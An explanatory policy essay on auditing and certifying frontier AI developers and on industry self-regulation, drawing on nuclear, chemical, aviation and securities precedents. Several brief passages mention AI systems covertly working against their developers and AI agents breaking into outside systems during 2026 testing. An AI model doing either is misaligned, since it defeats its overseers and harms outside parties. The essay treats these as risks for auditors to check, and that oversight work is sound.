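# Third-party audit and certification of frontier AI developers, and the credibility of industry-run bodies

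## What an audit or certificate of an AI developer claims

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, someone outside the company checks what it says about its own conduct and the safety of its models. Unlike other outsiders who test AI products, an auditor sees evidence that the company does not publish. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

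*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with authors from more than two dozen organisations, judged that auditing as it defines the term did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers have since promised more. Several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started to receive "employee-like access" to the company. People now use half a dozen terms for such arrangements, often interchangeably, although the terms differ in meaning.

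### One claim, five kinds of check

A developer's claim that its model cannot materially help anyone build a biological weapon depends on several smaller claims. In the chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons in one of its risk reports, Anthropic describes a threat model (who might attempt what), its models' capabilities and its own mitigations before giving an overall assessment. A mistake in any of these can make the overall assessment wrong.

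An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might put several hundred virology questions to the model, or watch novices plan laboratory work with its help. Either method produces a score, which may fall far short of supporting the developer's claim. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, has tried to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more critical. Many assessors assume that amateurs lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people do not pick up from text. Brent and McKelvey dispute this, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they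 are right, a reassuring evaluation could report accurate scores even though the developer's claim is false.

Verification means confirming that a particular statement is true. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, applies the term to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. It uses "validation" for claims about a future use, where the checker confirms only that the claim is plausible. A developer's statement that "We ran these tests in March and the model failed them" can be verified. The bioweapon claim that the model "cannot help" is about what strangers will manage to do with it in the future, so a checker can confirm at most that the evidence makes the claim plausible.

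An audit is wider in scope, because the auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the company meets requirements set beforehand in its own policy, an industry standard or a law. For the bioweapon claim, an auditor would ask which attackers the company had in mind, whether its tests matched them, whether the safeguards actually run, and who can switch them off. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as their own claims, because a company that claims only to have thought about safety would easily pass verification. They also grade the confidence an audit can support, using four AI Assurance Levels.

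Fixing the requirements before an audit lets readers tell which ones were not met. At OpenAI, an outside group, Apollo Research, is examining whether models could work covertly against their developers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims, any of which could fail on its own: that training did not reward such subversion, that hard testing does not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

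Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation fulfils specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, uses the ISO wording, "third-party attestation". When a company issues the statement about itself, the ISO term is a declaration. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, neither carries a contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A certificate for the bioweapon claim would therefore mean that model X met requirements Y on date Z, and its value as evidence would depend largely on Y. If Y is only a cap on the model's score on a biology quiz, the claim could remain unproven even if the certifier is honest and skilled.

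Accreditation is a formal demonstration of the "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" of an assessing body, such as a certifier, according to the definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*. It adds no evidence about the model, but it helps readers who cannot judge for themselves whether a testing laboratory has expertise in, for example, virology. The meaning of "certification" varies. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people who work in AI assurance, uses it for the qualifications of individual professionals, so "certified" can describe an auditor as well as a model.

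### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the company itself, or by a consultant whose work the company controls. A second-party check is done by a body with a user's interest in the product, such as a ministry that tests a model before buying it or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the company and has no user's interest in the product.

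Groves and colleagues use a different definition, in which an assessor with a contract with the company is a second party and one without is a third party. METR falls into different categories under the two schemes. Its staff at Anthropic work under binding agreements, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, so Groves and colleagues would call them a second party. But METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so it would count as a third party under ISO. The ISO sense is more useful for frontier AI, because practically anyone with inside access will have signed some agreement, and what matters is whether the company controls the conclusions.

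Even then, the label is less informative than one might hope. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This is about as close to the running example as real practice gets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio is working in the lowest of the company's three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish, which is a form of control.

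Four assessors come up more than any others:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced models, including AI agents that developers use internally.
- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
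- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before their release.

### Model, system, organisation

An auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or a whole organisation. The model is the trained network by itself. The deployed system is the model plus everything the developer adds to it, such as instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. The organisation includes all the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and the people and procedures that govern them.

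Testing the model without safeguards shows what help it could give someone building a weapon, while testing the deployed system shows whether someone with an ordinary account could get that help. Neither test covers other ways of gaining access, as a case from 2026 shows.

Anthropic runs classifiers, automated filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Anthropic later had a model check all the exchanges,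 and it flagged 1,197. The company's own staff produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to probe the safeguards. Manual review found no clearly worrying misuse, but the company still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible.

An evaluator with the bare model would have learned nothing of this, and a tester with a public account would have been looking at a different route into the model. Finding the gap took knowledge of who else had access and under what settings. (Anthropic found it itself, which is a point in favour of first-party checking.)

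Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about a company's overall risk from one component examined alone. An auditor may look at the safest product and miss a riskier one. The company may change a filter threshold the week after the audit. Or the public service may be well defended and the stored model poorly defended, so a thief could run a stolen copy without filters. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main object of the audit, though they concede that this is hard to achieve. A narrower audit is still worth having if its conclusions cover only what the auditor examined.

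An audit should also cover models that never reach customers. Developers use them for their own research, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems happened during testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early attempt to address this, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies.

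### Why outsiders need an intermediary

Publishing all the evidence for outsiders to judge, the simplest alternative to using an auditor, would be self-defeating for the bioweapon claim because the evidence would include the model's most dangerous answers and the methods that got past the filters. Anthropic cites both the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial sensitivity, for instance about training and computing power, as reasons for withholding material. Commercial sensitivity is the more convenient reason for the company, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason explains a given omission.

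The evidence also takes work to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Few customers or legislators could do such a review themselves, even if they had the documents.

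A developer holds the evidence about its own product and decides whether that product is safe enough to sell, while racing other developers to market. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. They also worry about groupthink, which can mislead even a company that is trying to be honest.

A reader who cannot check the developer cannot check the auditor either, so an audit helps only if the auditor has different incentives from the developer. Brundage and colleagues think it will, because a reputation for accuracy is all that an auditor has to sell. But evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, that they have to be careful if they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from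 killing us all. No pressure*. Auditors can face both pressures at once, and which one prevails will depend on how the audits are arranged.

### Who relies on the result

Governments want findings they can act on. A regulator could treat a bad finding on the bioweapon claim as grounds for an order or a fine, where the law allows, and a procurement office could refuse to buy. In September 2026 California enacted standards for "independent verification organizations" and a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Some developers ask for such obligations. Anthropic (2026), for example, proposes that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results.

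Customers mostly want to avoid assessing developers themselves. A law firm that buys a chatbot has little exposure to the risk of AI being used to make pathogens, but it would like a record showing that it chose with reasonable care, in case something goes wrong and it has to defend the choice in court. Insurers need more detail than a pass, because they have to tell one developer's risk from another's. Some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they cannot price it.

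The public uses audit results to decide how much to trust developers and what to demand of legislators. In a 2026 survey, roughly three in four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models. Members of the public are also the readers most likely to take "audited" to mean "safe". Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to find out.

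Rival developers read an audit for signs that a competitor is cutting corners. If the audit is credible, they have less reason to cut corners themselves. If only some companies submit to audits, the careful ones take on the burden, but the level of risk still depends on the careless ones. Rivals also worry about leaks because the same assessors work for several companies, so Anthropic generally doesn't share the architecture of its models with METR.

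Brundage and colleagues doubt that one kind of audit can serve all these readers. An audit light enough for a routine purchase would be too weak for a government making decisions about catastrophic risk.

### Five questions about credibility

Two lists published less than a month apart nearly agree on what makes an outside check credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Anthropic's four requirements, as summarized by Clubic, are expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Neither list specifies what the developer must do after a bad finding, so that has to be added as a fifth question.

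1. Is the assessor independent? A reader of the bioweapon audit should know who chose the assessor, who pays, and what other business the two have with each other.
2. Is the assessor competent? Someone has to understand both pathogens and the ways in which a test of an AI model can mislead. The science itself may be the limit: Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.
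3. What access did the assessor have? Someone who saw only the public product could not have found the contractor platforms.
4. What is the assessor free to publish? If the company can hold back an unfavourable report, the favourable ones that do appear tell the reader much less.
5. What are the consequences of a bad finding? They can be mild. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text. For the bioweapon claim a reader would want to know whether anyone could stop the release.

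## Who writes the rules: self-regulation, enforced self-regulation and licensed private regulators

Somebody has to write the requirements that an auditor checks a company against. AI developers understand the technology best, but they also gain the most from lenient rules. Legislators have less to gain from leniency but know less about the technology, and the systems may have changed before their rules take effect.

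The simplest arrangement is voluntary self-regulation, where a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules. Under enforced self-regulation, each company still writes its own rules, but a public regulator approves them and the law punishes breaches. In a more recent proposal, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how to check for them.

### Why companies can make good inspectors

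The case for self-regulation starts with the shortage of government inspectors. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) compared inspection rates for two groups of American securities dealers. The dealers' own association, a forerunner of FINRA, inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association.

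Company inspectors can also inspect more thoroughly than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager told Braithwaite about a test that no government inspector had the authority to run, in which understrength samples were slipped into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them or just write down "100%".

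But a company that can catch its own violations may not want to. Braithwaite expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money or made no difference to it, along with some profitable ones where setting an example for employees was worth the lost profit. He thought managers would commonly ignore their inspectors' recommendations about the other profitable violations.

He still thought voluntary industry bodies could usefully supplement government. Two competitors of the drug company Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. There was no industry body to tell, so they told Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Frontier AI developers could use such a channel too, since any of them can test a rival's public model.

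### Enforced self-regulation, step by step

Braithwaite's proposal keeps the inside inspectors and tries to make it costly to ignore them.

1. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. The legislature sets a minimum, which might be a level of harm that no company may exceed or a target such as halving deaths in coal mines by a given year.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment before it decides.
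3. The company pays for an internal compliance group that enforces the rules. Government inspectors mostly check that this group is independent and tough, and make occasional spot checks of their own.
4. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. If the company breaks its own approved rules, the agency can prosecute it.

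Most of the pressure on management comes from the duty to report. Suppose the head of a developer's safety team finds that a new model breaks the company's approved rule on biological weapons, and management wants to release it anyway. The safety head would have to report the disagreement to the regulator, and a prosecutor would then know which documents and witnesses to ask for. Braithwaite thought most executives would give in before that happened. He even worried that compliance directors might gain enough power to push companies further than the rules intended.

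Braithwaite would let a company keep the rest of its compliance group's reports secret, but only for as long as it followed the group's advice. He reached this compromise after looking at drug-testing laboratories, where American rules from 1978 required internal quality units. The industry argued that nobody would write frankly if government inspectors could read the units' reports, and the Food and Drug Administration agreed not to ask for them routinely.

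General rules tend to be either vague or very long, which is one reason to have each company write its own. Many countries, for example, require company accounts to be "true and fair", and a defendant can nearly always find an accountant who will call its practices fair. A rule written for one company can be specific because it doesn't have to fit banks, manufacturers and corner shops as well. It is also quicker to change, because it sets no precedent for other companies.

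Braithwaite also draws on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser to argue that the best level of strictness differs between companies. A company that cares only about money will comply when compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A stricter standard raises the cost of compliance but leaves the expected penalty roughly unchanged. The companies that still comply do better than before, but others now find it cheaper to take the risk, and beyond some point tightening the standard makes overall performance worse. Because that point varies, a regulator that approves rules one company at a time could demand more from those that can afford it.

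Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982, though no industry had all of it. Airlines wrote operating procedures for each new route, aviation authorities approved them, and breaches were punishable. American mine operators wrote their own roof-support plans. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for departing from the company's approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules.

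Most plans took the mining agency only a couple of person-days to approve, though an innovative one could take thirty. Braithwaite expected airline approvals to follow the same pattern, with little scrutiny for New York to London and a great deal for Auckland to Antarctica. He partly blamed the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, on regulators who had not given that route extra scrutiny. A new frontier model is more like the Antarctic flight than the London one, so an AI regulator could not count on saving time through routine approvals.

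### The enforcement pyramid and the third chair at the table

Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, made enforced self-regulation part of a larger theory of how regulators get companies to cooperate. They advise regulators to begin with persuasion, punish companies that cheat, and forgive those that start to comply. A regulator therefore needs a range of penalties, which they draw as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator only has to persuade. The higher levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the narrow top, permanent revocation.

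A regulator that can only punish a company by closing it down has less power than it appears to, because closure is too drastic for nearly all offences and the company knows this. Intermediate penalties help with this problem, and if they rise with each refusal to comply, they also remove the advantage of delay. When the penalty stays the same however long a company holds out, the company may as well hold out and negotiate, even if compliance would cost little.

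A second pyramid applies to the whole industry. Government starts with self-regulation and threatens to move up to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary government rules, and finally to rules whose penalties the regulator cannot waive. This threat gives companies a reason to make the lighter system work and to pressure any competitor that might undermine it.

All this depends on the regulator being able to impose the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. Braithwaite (2005) accepts in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, a later paper on poorer countries, that the approach needs a "big stick" and that big sticks are expensive. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, he cites a systematic review of what deters corporate crime, among other studies, as evidence that the approach works.

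Cooperation carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. An earlier study of ninety-six Australian regulators, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that agencies were more likely to cooperate than prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions make capture more likely. A regulator of frontier AI would probably meet all three.

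The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but both make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. In workplace safety, the obvious candidate is a trade union. Since a company could also win over the group, other groups should be able to compete for its seat.

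For frontier AI this would be difficult to arrange. The regulator's files on biological weapons would contain material that developers are right not to publish, so the group would need experts with security clearances and the money to pay them. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say the arrangement fails where the weaker party has no information or power of its own. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and expresses doubt that their remedies would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

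### Ten weaknesses, by the theory's own count

Ayres and Braithwaite list ten objections to enforced self-regulation, one more than the 1982 article, and answer them with varying success.

| Weakness | Their answer |
|---|---|
| The regulator must approve far more rules | Rules for one company are simpler to assess, and many will be standard |
| Government monitoring is sometimes more efficient | True for small companies, and where inspectors carry good ideas between firms |
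| Business gains more influence over the regulator | National minimum standards limit what local deals can give away |
| Companies face delay and paperwork | They save by following one rulebook instead of two |
| Courts may not accept private rules as law | American law already enforces some |
| Separate rules weaken the law's moral force | More convictions would strengthen it |
| Companies gain power over their employees | They have that power already, and government would gain a veto |
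| Companies will write rules that evade the spirit of the law | No satisfactory answer, though general rules have loopholes too |
| Managers cannot command obedience as government can | Legal backing for company rules helps them do so |
| Nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence | Separate reporting lines and criminal liability reduce the problem |

Evasion seems a worse problem for AI than for coal. A mining agency knows what a safe roof looks like. An AI developer could promise never to release a model that scores above some threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge, then choose a test that leaves out the most useful kinds of help. The rule would be precise and easy to enforce but would protect nobody. To spot the problem, a regulator would need experts who could have written the test themselves, and the shortage of such experts was one reason for letting companies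 draft the rules.

### Hiring the expertise: licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way round that scarcity. Government would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits. It would license several in each field so that they compete for customers on price and on methods, such as better tools for assessing risk. All of them would have to achieve the outcomes set by government, and any that failed to do so should lose their licence.

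Hadfield and Clark want to keep government in charge partly for democratic reasons. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contrasts exploding steamboat boilers with discrimination by AI systems. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards for boilers, and few people would object to that, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People do not agree in the same way about what counts as unfair treatment, yet a private standards body has published statistical measures of bias as if this were a technical question for engineers to settle.

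Catastrophic AI risk falls between the two. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help to start a pandemic, so in that respect it resembles the boiler case. But how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research is a political choice, and a private body that sets the threshold makes that choice for everyone else.

Governments can turn their aims into tests without private help. China's standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The standard appeared quickly and is easy to check. Hadfield and Clark note that its effect on the systems' quality and cost is still unknown.

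*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. Ball wants several certifiers so that different approaches can compete, and he would certify companies rather than individual models because models now change almost weekly.

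An opt-in system has to offer developers something they want, such as protection from lawsuits. That protection is worth most to a developer that expects to lose in court, and if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what users do, a careless company gives up little by staying out. It also deprives victims of a legal claim because of a certificate that may be wrong. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, wants participation to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom thinks competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better.

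Competition could also work against safety, because under most of these plans developers would choose and pay their certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of companies and private regulators to study the incentives government could give those regulators. It finds that paying regulators only for the violations they catch works poorly, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking and the regulators then have less reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying them regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found, which requires somebody else to discover what they missed.

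### Nuclear power: an industry body with a regulator behind it

Nobody has yet run a regulatory market for frontier AI, so the better evidence comes from industries that have policed themselves for decades.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American company with a nuclear plant, including those that ran theirs well, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO worked because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the industry.

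INPO sets standards for running a plant and sends teams to inspect each one every couple of years. The teams include staff on loan from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO grades the plants and keeps its reports from the public, but the chief executives hear how the plants compare at a private annual meeting, where the head of a poor performer has to sit among his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

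Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its top management, and the most senior executives left. By Rees's account, INPO had the detailed knowledge but needed the regulator's power to make a stubborn member listen.

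Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in safety during the 1980s, when emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The federal regulator also tightened its demands in those years, so his history cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO alone. INPO probably did far more of the monitoring than the regulator did. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that the government monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities at American nuclear plants each year.

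### Chemicals: codes without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Every member had to commit to the codes, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that did not comply.

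Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law already required from factories to compare members' plants with those of chemical companies that had not joined, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The comparison gave more weight to the more poisonous substances. Members tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members.

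The study was observational, and the companies that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up. Still, one would expect this result if membership had no conditions, because companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining and need do nothing more once they join. The association later required members to get outside certification.

The programme may have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that participation made accidents at chemical plants less likely. Companies may have had more reason to prevent explosions, which make the news and can destroy a plant, than to cut emissions faster. That would fit Braithwaite's prediction that voluntary programmes mostly stop the violations that cost a company money.

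### The 737 MAX: when the inside inspectors answer to the company

Aviation shows that oversight can go wrong even with a public regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking of designs against those rules. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf while being paid by Boeing and supervised by its managers. Under an older system, such employees had dealt more directly with FAA engineers.

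Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Transportation Committee's report on its investigation, found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and that key FAA staff did not know. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.

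An internal survey from 2016 suggests why they might have kept quiet. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

Manufacturers' employees had checked aircraft for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. But Boeing's arrangement lacked the two protections Braithwaite cared about most: a compliance group outside the control of production managers, and a personal duty, backed by criminal law, to report when those managers overrule the group. An AI safety team that reports to the executive in charge of product launches would be in much the same position.

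### What frontier AI has and what it lacks

The three industries suggest why industry rule-writing worked for nuclear power, though three cases cannot prove a general law. The nuclear companies shared a reputation, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved, and they were few enough to watch one another. INPO could detect poor performance by counting events such as emergency shutdowns, well before anybody died. A public regulator could also close a plant. Responsible Care's members shared a reputation too, but nobody was ready to punish those that did nothing. In Boeing's case, the regulator had the power to act but did not learn of the problems in time.

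Frontier AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one company's model would bring demands for laws that bind them all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and one company's scandal may send business to another. American nuclear operators in the 1980s could share what they learned without losing customers, because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories. For AI developers, sharing safety information could also bring trouble under competition law, which is one reason Ball wants an outside body to handle it.

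Only a handful of companies work at the frontier at any given moment, so peer review in INPO's style is feasible. But the group is less stable than it looks. Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability gets about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which puts it within reach of many more companies. Developers can also avoid an AI industry body by declining to join, or may be in another country, whereas a nuclear operator could not open a plant without a licence.

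The weakest point is how observable failures are. Some are obvious, such as when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. Others leave little trace. The public learned that filters were missing on Anthropic's contractor platforms because the company checked and disclosed it. Developers also have no agreed equivalent of the emergency shutdown, a frequent, harmless event that everyone counts the same way and that outsiders can use to see which company is getting careless. An industry body could start by defining one.

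Private regulation needs a credible public threat behind it, and governments are still deciding how far that threat should go. Fathom compared three American proposals from mid-2026. A draft federal bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic wanted government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI's plan gave government only an advisory role. An advisory role would not have been enough to close Peach Bottom, whose owner had been getting advice from INPO for years.

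## Industry-run bodies for frontier AI

The largest AI developers have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes safety advice but cannot make its members follow it. In 2026 several developers proposed stronger arrangements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a testing body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own standards body, and six companies signed a set of safety promises at the White House.

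Anyone judging an industry-run body needs to know who founded it, who funds it and who sits on its board. They also need to know whether it can inspect companies, whether it can punish them, and whether it must publish its findings.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum has no power to inspect or punish a member, and no duty to publish what it learns about one. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model can now warn others as well as the rival, which the drug companies that tested MER/29 could not do.

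The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three things an outside assessor can do. If a developer reports that its model scored just below the company's danger threshold for biological weapons, an assessor could confirm the result by rerunning the test with the same prompts and scoring, or by checking whether the questions measured the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. An assessor could also test whether the result is robust by using different methods, including attempts to break through the safeguards. Finally, an assessor could supplement the developer's staff, for instance by designing a virology test that nobody at the company knew how to write, which may well improve the test but isn't a check on the developer.

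Much of this is sound technical advice. The Forum also openly acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents see the safeguards as designed, which may differ from the safeguards in operation. The filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms were one such gap.

The developer still controls most of what makes an assessment credible. It chooses when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look, and it gives them "only the minimum information necessary". Caution about security is reasonable, but an assessor who receives the minimum can't easily tell what else to ask for. The Forum also lets a company's own staff carry out some of the "open-ended" assessments, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Because there were no agreed standards to prescribe, the Forum only describes what members do or have considered, which gives developers no requirements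 to breach.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, while running Google DeepMind, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body with more authority. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would test the most powerful models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis said most of the money would probably come from the industry, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

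His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, though people often call this arrangement self-regulation.

### How FINRA works

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. A firm cannot avoid a strict rule by resigning its membership, and a firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business.

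FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, and it can bar someone from the industry for refusing. It can also fine, suspend or expel firms. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions and keeps a free database where investors can look up a broker's record. Its bylaws require more public members than industry members on the board.

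FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can penalise it. The arrangement resembles enforced self-regulation, except that one rulebook covers the whole industry.

Even with this backing, a private body's powers have limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An American AI body that claimed the power to stop a release on its own could expect a similar challenge.

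### How the NASD failed to police its own market

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), also had compulsory membership and SEC oversight. Braithwaite had compared its inspection rate favourably with the government's. But the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market, and the dealers who traded there were among its most influential members.

A dealer posts two prices for a share, one at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If they all quoted only in quarters, the difference could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the difference were one-eighth.

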